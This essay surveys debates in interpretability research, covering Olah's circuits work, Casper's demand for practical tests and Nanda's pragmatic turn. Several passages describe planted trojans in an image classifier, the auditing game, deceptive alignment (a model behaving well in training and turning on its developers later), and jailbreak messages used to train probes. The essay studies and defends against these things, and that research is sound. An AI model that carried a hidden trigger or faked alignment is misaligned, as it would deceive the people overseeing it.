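# Interpretability research as basic science or as an engineering tool

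## What interpretability is, and Olah's case for treating it as a natural science

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does internally and why. Networks need explaining because of how engineers make them. Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, compares them with ordinary software in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). In ordinary software, a person writes source code and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. With a neural network, engineers set a training objective and training produces a huge table of numbers, with nothing like source code in between. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network in terms of its internal parts, classically by reverse-engineering them, which in Olah's terms means recovering the missing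 source code.

Interpretability researchers disagree about which projects deserve the effort and what would count as success. Olah treats networks as objects of natural science, to be explored with curiosity and described truthfully. Stephen Casper asks for tools that beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand fully, or nearly so, how a network computes. In 2025 the team moved to pragmatic interpretability, in which it chooses work for its relevance to AI safety problems and uses whatever method works. It checks this work on proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for goals nobody can test yet.

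### Basic concepts

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights learned in training and adds up the results. In many networks, it outputs zero if the sum is negative. The neurons' outputs for a given input are called activations. In a layer of 500 neurons, they form a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a space of 500 dimensions.

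A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. Sometimes the direction coincides with a single neuron, which makes the feature easy to find. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out a computation, as when detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars.

Networks often store more features than they have neurons, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things. This is superposition. The best-known tool against it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In the notation of Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, an SAE approximates an activation vector x as

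x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the input. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so most of the fᵢ(x) come out at zero.

A probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is false. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, for example by prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. A baseline is the simpler or standard method that a new method has to beat. For a lie detector that uses an SAE, the baseline might be a probe, or just asking the model.

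### The microscope and the three claims

*Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes how several sciences began when scientists could look more closely at something. It appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped to found. Microscopes revealed cells, and x-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA. The closer look also changed what scientists were studying. Cell biology is a different enquiry from zoology, not just a more careful version of it. Olah and colleagues wondered whether the study of neural networks had reached a similar point. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed to examine single neurons and even single weights, and to spend thousands of hours on it if necessary. They studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories,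 about a hundred of which are kinds of dog.

The essay makes three claims about neural networks, modeled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, which Olah and colleagues call universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but his third, that cells form freely as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues call their own claims speculative, but argue that a strong claim can be worth making even if it turns out to be wrong.

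Universality has the weakest support, and Olah and his co-authors admit that their evidence is anecdotal. They had seen two kinds of low-level detector recur in four vision networks of different design. One responds to curves. The other, the high-low frequency detector, responds to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. If universality holds strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to study each network separately, which would mean picking a few socially important models and hoping that these stopped changing every year.

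### Ten neurons that detect curves

Nearly everyone accepted that the first layers of a vision network detect edges, but many doubted that later neurons really detect ears or cars. Curve detectors were a deliberate test case because they fall between edge detectors and these disputed neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation.

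Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves, and four of them concern behaviour. In feature visualisation, an optimiser changes the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron fire more strongly, and for these neurons it reliably produces curves. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the link is causal. The training photographs that excite a neuron most show curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately show flatter or tilted curves. The researchers can also use artificial drawings to vary orientation and curvature as they choose. When they rotate a photograph, one neuron gradually stops firing while the neuron for the next orientation starts.

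The other three kinds come from the circuit. The weights that feed a curve detector have a readable pattern. At each point along the curve, earlier, cruder curve detectors excite the detector if their orientation matches and inhibit it if their orientation is opposed. Curve detectors in turn feed later neurons that would be expected to use curves, such as detectors for circles and spirals. The last test is to discard the trained weights and write new ones by hand, using only an understanding of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did this, and its artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said that researchers can even splice a hand-written piece into the original network in place of the part it imitates.

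Rebuilding the circuit by hand is a hard test to pass by luck, because an explanation of the weights that omits something essential will produce a circuit that doesn't work. But passing shows only that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves much as the network does, and the original weights may be doing other things as well. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and they cannot rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus.

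*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines the neurons' behaviour in detail and acknowledges what remains unresolved. It reports that simple drawings of curves could drive a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations went with curves, but they are rare. When the team weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The team suspects that labelling errors and noisy images explain much of the rest, partly because Cammarata began seeing afterimages after hundreds of pictures and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawing could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. They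 had expected to spend a week studying this family of neurons, but it took months.

The ten neurons, the best studied in the network, also left gaps in the range of orientations they covered. Four years later, Gorton trained SAEs on the same network and found further curve features that filled several of those gaps. The SAEs also split a puzzling neuron, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, mostly into two ordinary curve detectors. A double-curve feature remained, but it shrank as Gorton raised the penalty on using many features.

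### Cats, cars and 25 connections

Another neuron in InceptionV1 has a worse form of the same problem. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimised images from feature visualisation contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, and give no sign of a subtle property that the three share.

To read a circuit, a researcher has to know what the neurons at both ends of a weight represent. A positive weight from a window detector to a car detector means that windows count as evidence for cars. But if two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers all 25 pairings of their meanings, and Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider those 25 connections individually. If most neurons were like this, researchers could not read the weights, and the claim that they can study circuits rigorously would fail in practice even if circuits existed.

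They also found the network mixing different features in the same neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, probably because sharing neurons lets the network use fewer of them. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they rarely appear together.

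The problem is worse in language models, which need many more features than vision models. Most of these features rarely occur, so packing them together does the least harm. In the 2023 talk, Olah said that much of the field's useful work would depend on solving superposition, because features that haven't been separated leave room for unexpected behaviour. SAEs have since brought a great deal of progress, though researchers dispute how far they can go. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah noted that an SAE with 13 million features had found some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while the company's model Claude also had information about small coffee shops there. Olah guessed that a hundred times as many features remained unseen, and called them dark matter.

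### True statements or useful ones

Olah and colleagues turn to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* to address how researchers should judge an account of a circuit. Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which a community shares a paradigm, from periods when it has none. A paradigm settles what the objects of study are, which methods are legitimate and how to recognise a good answer. Interpretability had settled none of these questions in 2020, and Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), still considered it open whether "feature" was even the right concept.

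Fields in this state tend to borrow standards from neighbouring fields. Researchers from machine learning wanted a benchmark that scores how well an interpretability method performs, and Casper later made a similar demand for evaluation on practical tasks. Researchers from human-computer interaction wanted user studies, which test whether an explanation helps people, for instance to predict what the system will do. Olah and colleagues take their standard from biology instead. They treat a network as something like an organism, about which researchers make empirical claims that could turn out false. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the question "is whether a statement is true", which is separate from whether it is useful.

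A claim about a circuit is falsifiable because anyone can edit the network's weights and test what should happen if the claim is true. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads facing left and another for dog heads facing right. The two inhibit each other, and a later neuron combines them into a detector for heads facing either way. If that account is right, deleting the inhibitory weights should make the left-facing detectors respond more to heads that face right. A researcher can write down this prediction before running the edited network. If a circuit is small enough, researchers can check the claim mathematically, since they know every weight. Olah and his colleagues had not yet run the editing test on the dog circuit when they described it, so their evidence did not yet meet their own standard.

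A finding about neurons can sometimes predict behaviour that an outsider would notice. In CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, OpenAI's researchers found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. When they then stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified it as an iPod. Olah told 80,000 Hours that concrete predictions like this give much more confidence that researchers have understood something. Testing whether a finding is true is therefore fairly similar to testing it in practice.

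Olah and colleagues concede that statements about circuits cover far less than statements about a model's behaviour. They hope that, with enough effort, statements about behaviour can be broken down into statements about circuits. By Olah's estimate, the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood in 2021 had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions. Olah saw several ways to narrow the gap, such as describing a repeated pattern once instead of describing each part separately. Recognising that curve detectors are rotated copies of one another had simplified the curve circuit about fiftyfold, though this is small compared with a gap of more than a millionfold.

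### Working from the bottom up

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) argues for starting with a network's smallest parts, even though the questions people care about concern the whole, because researchers who start with a hypothesis can easily fool themselves. Suppose a researcher guesses that a certain layer of a vision model detects dog heads, and trains a probe on that layer to check. The probe works very well. But the layer may only contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which the next layer combines into a dog-head detector. The probe succeeds because these parts together predict a dog's head so accurately, even though the network hasn't yet computed one. A large network contains so much computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis that a researcher looking for confirmation will usually find it.

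This mistake matters when a researcher uses the probe to reason about the mechanism, for instance to decide which part to remove or to predict what the network will do with a snout on its own. It makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether there is a dog in the picture.

Olah wants what he calls an epistemic foundation to guard against such mistakes. Mathematicians seldom work from axioms and programmers seldom read machine instructions, but both can go down to that level when a claim is in doubt. Features and circuits would be that level for neural networks. Most researchers would work with larger structures, comparable to organs in anatomy, and would examine circuits to settle an argument. The analogy assumes that researchers can check claims at the lower level. This is possible for a mathematical proof, at least in principle, but the essay acknowledges that superposition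 prevented it for large language models in 2023.

Another reason Olah distrusts starting from hypotheses is that the guesses are poor. He told 80,000 Hours that he would never have predicted that about 5% of the last layer of CLIP concerns geography. As far as he knew, no one had predicted high-low frequency detectors either. Researchers who test only for what they already suspect will miss things like these, and may miss some of the dangers in a future system for the same reason.

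The same distrust lies behind Olah's advice on choosing projects. A note in *Interpretability Dreams* recommends that researchers in so young a field follow their own tastes, including aesthetic ones, and expects more from this than from "explicit back-chaining from safety goals". Back-chaining means working backward from a desired outcome to the steps that would lead to it, and Olah thinks nobody understands the field well enough to do that yet. The note offers no evidence beyond the experience of Olah's team and the general history of science, which also shows that curiosity can take a long time to produce results. According to *Zoom In*, microscopes languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made them a scientific instrument, and a field that hopes to make AI safe may not have that long.

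### In defence of pictures

Much of the evidence for features and circuits consists of images that readers have to inspect, and this has made some researchers respect the field less. A longtime colleague once casually told Olah that all interpretability research was bullshit. Olah and Jermyn reply that sciences are usually qualitative at first. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and scientists only began counting white blood cells much later.

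Olah and Jermyn object that a single number hides most of what it summarises. The four datasets in Anscombe's quartet, a standard example in statistics, have the same averages, spreads and correlations but look completely different when plotted. In a mature field, people know what their metrics measure. In interpretability, Olah and Jermyn argue, researchers too often define a metric, assert that it corresponds to the property they care about, and then measure it very precisely, even though the correspondence is doubtful. They give an example from their own team, which changed how it trained SAEs and got promising summary statistics. The researchers realised that these statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features themselves.

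Metrics work well for deciding between a few known hypotheses, but researchers in a new field do not yet know which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s listing explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, however careful the measurements.

Olah and Jermyn propose using the "signal of structure" to separate discoveries from wishful thinking. This is a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or come from the instrument. Hooke's cells qualify, and so do the weights between curve detectors, which rotate with the detectors' preferred orientation. Such a pattern counts even if the researcher picked it from hundreds of uninteresting ones. They say the test fails for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, because these maps can look richly structured only because the image was. They also grant that it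 is very easy to fool oneself in qualitative work.

The signal of structure establishes less than Olah's programme needs. The authors remark that people could argue over the interpretation of the curve weights, but that something is clearly there. Identifying that something as a particular algorithm required the other tests, especially rebuilding the circuit by hand, and researchers have spent months testing very few circuits this way.

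### Safety as the destination

Olah also cares about practical use. *Interpretability Dreams* states that "our goal is safety", next to a passage on the beauty of neural networks, which Olah thinks would justify the work anyway. He had this goal before *Zoom In*. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out Olah's reasoning in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), after long exchanges with him. The most important benefit Olah saw was catching problems before release. His team practised for this with an auditing game, in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a cat and a dog as rifles. Another researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the errors.

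The most ambitious version of Olah's case explains why he wants a complete account of a network rather than a few useful parts. Testing covers only the situations that testers think of, but people would like to know that a powerful model will never deliberately deceive them in any situation. Olah suggests that a full list of the model's features might make this checkable, since one could go through the list and establish that none of them takes part in deliberate deception. An incomplete list would not be enough, because a dangerous feature could be missing from it. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of failure.

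Olah told 80,000 Hours that partial success would still reduce the danger, even if researchers understood only the part of a model that handles social reasoning, or caught only some problems some of the time. Asked in the same interview whether interpretability had yet made any system work better or more reliably, he said that it had revealed things worth worrying about, but that he knew of no very compelling case in which the understanding had then led to an improved network.

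## Casper's case for judging interpretability by practical tasks

Stephen Casper's criticism starts from the gap Olah had admitted between understanding networks and improving them. In February 2023, while a doctoral student at MIT, Casper published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts that he later extended. He observed that almost every plan for making AI safe included interpretability, yet engineers working on real problems hardly used its tools. He concluded that most of the research was not very productive and might stay that way.

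### No easier curve for interesting methods

Early in the series, Casper tells a parable about two researchers trying to understand and fix a classifier with racial biases. Its moral is that researchers shouldn't favor a difficult or interesting method over an easy one. An engineer wants to find the bias and remove it. If reading through the classifier's mistakes works as well as reverse-engineering the network, the reverse-engineering adds nothing to the repair, even if researchers learn a lot from it.

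Casper doubts that "interpretability" is a useful category for an engineer, because its tools compete with everything else that helps people describe, evaluate or debug a model. He is especially critical of saliency maps, which Olah also distrusts, because a researcher can only make one for an image they already have, and could learn much the same by checking how the network labels similar images. To expose double standards, Casper also lists practical achievements that didn't involve studying circuits, and asks readers how excited they would be if circuits researchers had produced them.

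In the series, Casper still recommends exploratory work as a way to find new tools, alongside benchmarks, combinations of existing tools and the search for flaws in deployed systems. In a May 2023 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that engineers benefit from basic science all the time and that the field needs a mixture. He stressed engineering because powerful AI might arrive soon, because most interpretability research within AI safety already leaned toward basic understanding, and because practical tests show sooner whether a field is making progress.

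He also told Filan that people had been promising a great deal from basic science since about 2017 but had made no particularly remarkable progress. He added that deep learning has advanced far more through empirical work than through theory. That point is a stronger objection to theorists than to Olah, whose evidence comes from experiments on trained networks. The lack of remarkable progress is harder to answer, though six years is not long for a new science. How much it should count against basic science depends largely on how soon the tools will be needed.

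### What counts as a test

Casper sorts evaluations by how much they demand. In the least demanding kind, a researcher looks at some results and asserts an explanation. He considers a weak or ad hoc test better, but still not enough. Casper wants tasks that an engineer might need done, and he describes three types. Researchers can predict how a network will handle interesting new inputs, or use what they have learned to make controlled edits to its behaviour. They can also replace a network that does a nontrivial job with a simpler system reverse-engineered from it.

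Olah's team had done small versions of some of these tasks. They tested a prediction about CLIP by sticking a note that said "iPod" on an apple, and they replaced part of a network with a hand-written curve circuit. But Olah prefers falsifiable claims to benchmarks, and he valued these successes as evidence that an explanation was true. Casper also wants to know whether another method would have done the job better. Anyone could have tried the apple test, for example, without first studying the inside of the network.

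Casper finds four faults in most mechanistic work from the AI safety community. Researchers cherry-pick their results, presenting the neurons and circuits that made sense. They study toy problems, often ones that a person could solve with a short program instead of deep learning. Their methods scale badly because they require long hours of expert work. Finally, their research seldom accomplishes anything useful.

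Casper worries most about the dependence on experts. He thinks the hard part of explaining a mechanism is coming up with the right hypothesis. A clever person can guess it on a toy problem, but is unlikely to do so for a large model. In 2023 he argued that automating the generation of hypotheses was the only kind of mechanistic work that the AI safety community should prioritise. Olah also thinks people guess poorly, but concluded that they should look at the network before forming hypotheses. Casper's objection also applies to this approach if people have to examine the network themselves.

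### Twelve planted flaws

One of Casper's own tests uses trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network so that a trigger in the input produces an unexpected output. Whoever plants a trojan knows the right answer, so they can check whether an interpretability tool has found it. Casper also thinks trojans are technically very similar to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and turns on its developers later, when it detects a cue to do so. Ordinary testing would very likely miss both trojans and deceptive alignment.

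In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in ResNet50, an image classifier, by tampering with some of its training data. Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label the photograph a bullfrog. Another four were changes of style. For example, the network labeled a piggy bank a ruler when it was redrawn in the texture of jellybeans. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, whose presence in a photograph made the network label it a cicada. The pasted pictures worked at least 92% of the time and the styles at least 82%, but the ordinary objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

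The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools on images that already contained a pasted trigger, and measured how closely each tool's map matched the trigger's position. Few of the tools clearly outperformed an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using any information about the network.

They then tested nine methods that create images from scratch to provoke the output in question, and so can be used when nobody has a picture of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people succeed more than half the time, and Casper later gave the best result as 49%. No method worked for the style triggers.

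One comparison bears on Olah's plan to work from the smallest parts upward. Visualising the ten internal neurons that did most to raise the wrong output helped people less than visualising the output neuron directly. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through patterns across many neurons, while a visualisation of any single neuron also shows features unrelated to the trigger. Olah's team had met a similar problem in the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The result is a reason to be cautious about interpreting single neurons, but the benchmark did not include SAEs, which were meant to avoid this problem.

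The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its benchmark. It has only twelve trojans, and multiple-choice answers may depend on how the researchers chose the options. Networks also learn trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may be much harder to find. Casper and colleagues therefore doubt that failure on the benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. Three of the four methods with the best average results came from Casper's own line of research, and the team built two of those three on the method that had led the earlier comparison. In September 2023 Casper announced a public competition based on the benchmark. Entrants could try to beat the 49%, or to identify four secret trojans by any method.

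### Two networks with secret programs

Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to recovering a network's missing source code, and Casper's other test required researchers to do nearly that. He wrote two secret programs that label inputs 0 or 1, trained a small network on the labels from each, and published the networks in February 2023. To win, a researcher had to recover the program and explain how the network worked. The puzzles were still toy problems, but the people solving them had not chosen them for convenience. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months, in about 24 working hours each, plus a few days for further tests and writing up. Casper had expected the puzzles to remain unsolved for longer.

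The first network labelled pictures of handwritten digits. Casper's program compared each picture with a single image of a 1, and gave the label 1 to pictures very close to it or very far from it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that responded to pictures resembling this image and 31 that responded to pictures resembling its negative. If either group fired strongly enough, the network labelled the picture 1. They tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. About 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

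In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he regretted publishing the image of the 1 as a hint, because it helped somebody find the program with a black-box approach, just by playing with the network. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

The second network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network used in chatbots. It labelled pairs of whole numbers according to a program that combined squares, square roots and a repeating pattern. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network computed two scores for each pair and answered 1 only if both passed a threshold. It made little use of attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. When they fixed attention at its average values,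 accuracy across all pairs fell only from 98.6% to 92.7%. The network had mostly memorised the labels in compressed form and filled the gaps from neighbouring points. They argued that recovering Casper's program from the network was infeasible because the network had never learned it.

Casper declared the puzzle solved, "just with an asterisk". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider the missing program a failure, because they had wanted to know what the network did and had largely found out. They seem right about this, since knowing Casper's program would not show where the network departs from it. But Casper saw the result as a counterexample to the hope that networks contain neat, readable algorithms. If large models mostly interpolate between remembered examples, a correct description of one may be long and have no simple structure. One tiny network is not enough to establish how common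 this is.

The result also undermined the idea that people could learn about the world by studying a model that has mastered some subject. Casper would have liked an explanation of why the network's mistakes clustered near curved boundaries between the two labels, but the result didn't provide one.

One reader objected to Casper's wish to move beyond toy problems altogether. The reader argued that toy problems take few resources, are open to more people, and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time. The reader added that new methods often perform badly at first, and that researchers need a place to improve them before committing many resources. Casper replied that toy problems, cherry-picking and poor scaling had helped keep mechanistic interpretability unproductive.

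### Ten predictions about an Anthropic paper

In May 2024 Anthropic was about to publish a paper on SAEs trained on Claude Sonnet, one of its full-sized language models. On 5 May Casper predicted what the paper would contain and gave each item a probability. The forecasting site Manifold preserves the list on the page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The last column below shows how each item affected the score he then gave the paper.

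| Prediction | Probability | In the paper? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Edits that turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
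| Removing abilities that the SAE's training data did not cover | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did cover | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not cover | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Using the SAE to flag abnormal inputs | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
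| Arbitrary edits, not chosen because they looked easy | 5% | No | −0.05 |

An item to which Casper gave probability p earned 1 − p points if the paper contained it and lost p points if not. The three items that appeared earned 0.26 points and the seven that did not lost exactly 1, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, although it contained every item he thought likely and none that he thought unlikely.

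In effect, the score is the number of accomplishments minus the 3.74 that Casper expected. One more accomplishment would have made it positive. If the ten items were independent, Casper's probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of the seven unlikely ones would appear. The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. Some of the items also had little to do with explaining a model. Casper himself said that fine-tuning through an SAE and removing abilities that its training data did not cover would not really be interpretability.

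The items on the list support Casper's case better than the total does. Other researchers had already done things like the first three, and Casper had warned that none of them would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. Manifold also ran a small play-money market on whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet by 26 May 2025, and it resolved to no.

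### The charge of safety-washing

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments", but wondered whether safety-washing might explain Anthropic's recent interpretability work better than practical concern for safety. Safety-washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety to improve a company's image. He complained that Anthropic drew general claims from selected examples, left out earlier research on how interpretability can mislead, and promoted each paper heavily without submitting it to peer review. He thought this had political consequences. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed in a policy paper that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes.

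Several commenters thought Casper was unfair. They said that Anthropic had stated the limits of its work and had admitted in the paper that it was unclear whether the team was measuring what it cared about. They blamed the false claim on the firm that had made it. One also argued that finding out whether SAEs work on a large model is an important result, because the experiment might well have failed and independent researchers could not have run it, whereas they could run many of the comparisons Casper wanted.

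Casper was also asked whether steering the model with SAE features already counted as a practical task. He replied that the team had picked features that looked promising and then shown that it could steer with them. He said a fairer test would be to choose a list of edits beforehand and compare SAEs with other ways of making them. He conceded that this would be hard to do well, because training an SAE takes so much computing power before anyone can make the first edit. He accepted many of the other replies as fair, but still thought broad claims from Anthropic had helped create the public misunderstanding.

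The missing comparisons leave a gap in the case for SAEs as tools. But they are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a team that sincerely followed Olah's approach would also have started by checking whether the features existed.

### Five tiers of rigour

In a later instalment, also from 2024, Casper organised his demands into five tiers. The lowest is pontification, where researchers assert an explanation after looking at results. The second is basic science, where they use the explanation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirm it. The third is toy or "streetlight" demonstrations, where they do a useful kind of task but choose a case where success is easy. The fourth, useful engineering, requires convincing evidence that an interpretability tool does a job better than other methods, or does one that they can't. The highest tier is a net benefit to safety.

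The ladder measures how close research has come to helping with safety, and reflects little of how well researchers have established a finding. Years of careful work on curve detectors would rank in the second tier, below a quick demonstration of steering on a convenient example. Olah would be unlikely to accept this as a ranking of scientific quality.

Casper thought research had barely reached the tier of useful engineering. His example was a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level, and taught them to skilled human players, who found them useful. He ranked a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues high among the demonstrations. They removed a known gender bias from a small language model without using labels that would have separated gender from the property the model was supposed to detect, which is closer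 to how engineers encounter such problems.

By then Casper had become more hopeful. Nanda had publicised a forecasting market on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. Casper thought the market's 63% estimate was too low. He also gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would find and fix a harmful behaviour as well as standard methods could. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that this prediction depended too much on what a team happened to put into one paper, and advised him to set dates instead. Nanda's team later found that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than probes and steering on concepts researchers already had in mind, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

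Casper has continued to work with people he criticised. He, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). His demand for practical tests has also become more common. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes that the field make usefulness for concrete decisions a core criterion, while keeping room for theoretical work. Its checklist for researchers includes naming the problem they eventually want to solve and the people who could act on their findings, proposing specific actions, and, where possible, carrying these out and showing the effects.

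Casper had begun to worry about what would happen if the tools succeeded. He expects mechanistic methods to favour defenders, because removing a dangerous ability from a model should generally be easier than adding one. But a company could also use these methods to make its models more capable, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. He has little confidence that the leading AI companies would use them only for good. A tool could then beat every baseline without making people safer, and Casper wrote that in that case all the work on it would have been wasted from the standpoint of safety.

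## Nanda's team and the turn to pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda began on Olah's side of the disagreement. He worked on language models under Olah at Anthropic and did independent research before running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In a short biography reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*, he described the team's job as trying to reverse-engineer the algorithms a trained network had learned.

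By July 2025 Nanda no longer expected to finish that job. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that month for 80,000 Hours, summarised the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%. The same worry had led Olah to want a complete list of a model's features. Nanda instead gave up on certainty, saying that people shouldn't expect any branch of AI safety to guarantee that a model will never deceive them, and that a tool that finds deception fairly reliably is still very valuable alongside other safeguards.

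Nanda had also seen how easily researchers misread a good result. In a well-known experiment he cited, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave directions to Rome when someone asked how to get to the tower, so the edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another. But if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a new association strong enough to override the old one.

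### Sparse autoencoders put to work

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would turn any activation into a list of readable features, which would have made most other interpretability work far easier. To compare SAEs with the same number of active features, researchers replace a model's activations with each SAE's approximation and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The team designed SAEs that did better on this measure and showed that the technique still worked on very large models.

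But nobody could say what a better score meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the team didn't know how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the scores can mislead. Researchers tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

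The team then began asking what people could do with an SAE that they couldn't do without one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and other team members reported negative results on this question in 2025. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' messages to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller open models. They expected SAEs to have an advantage when the messages differed from the training data. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in that data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should be less able to do this, and might rely on the relevant concepts instead.

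They trained the probes on 4,046 messages. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as those asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. For the hard test, they used 3,850 messages from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking harmless requests that were not in the training data.

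The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the hard test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every harmful message ranks above every harmless one. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and handled new messages of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

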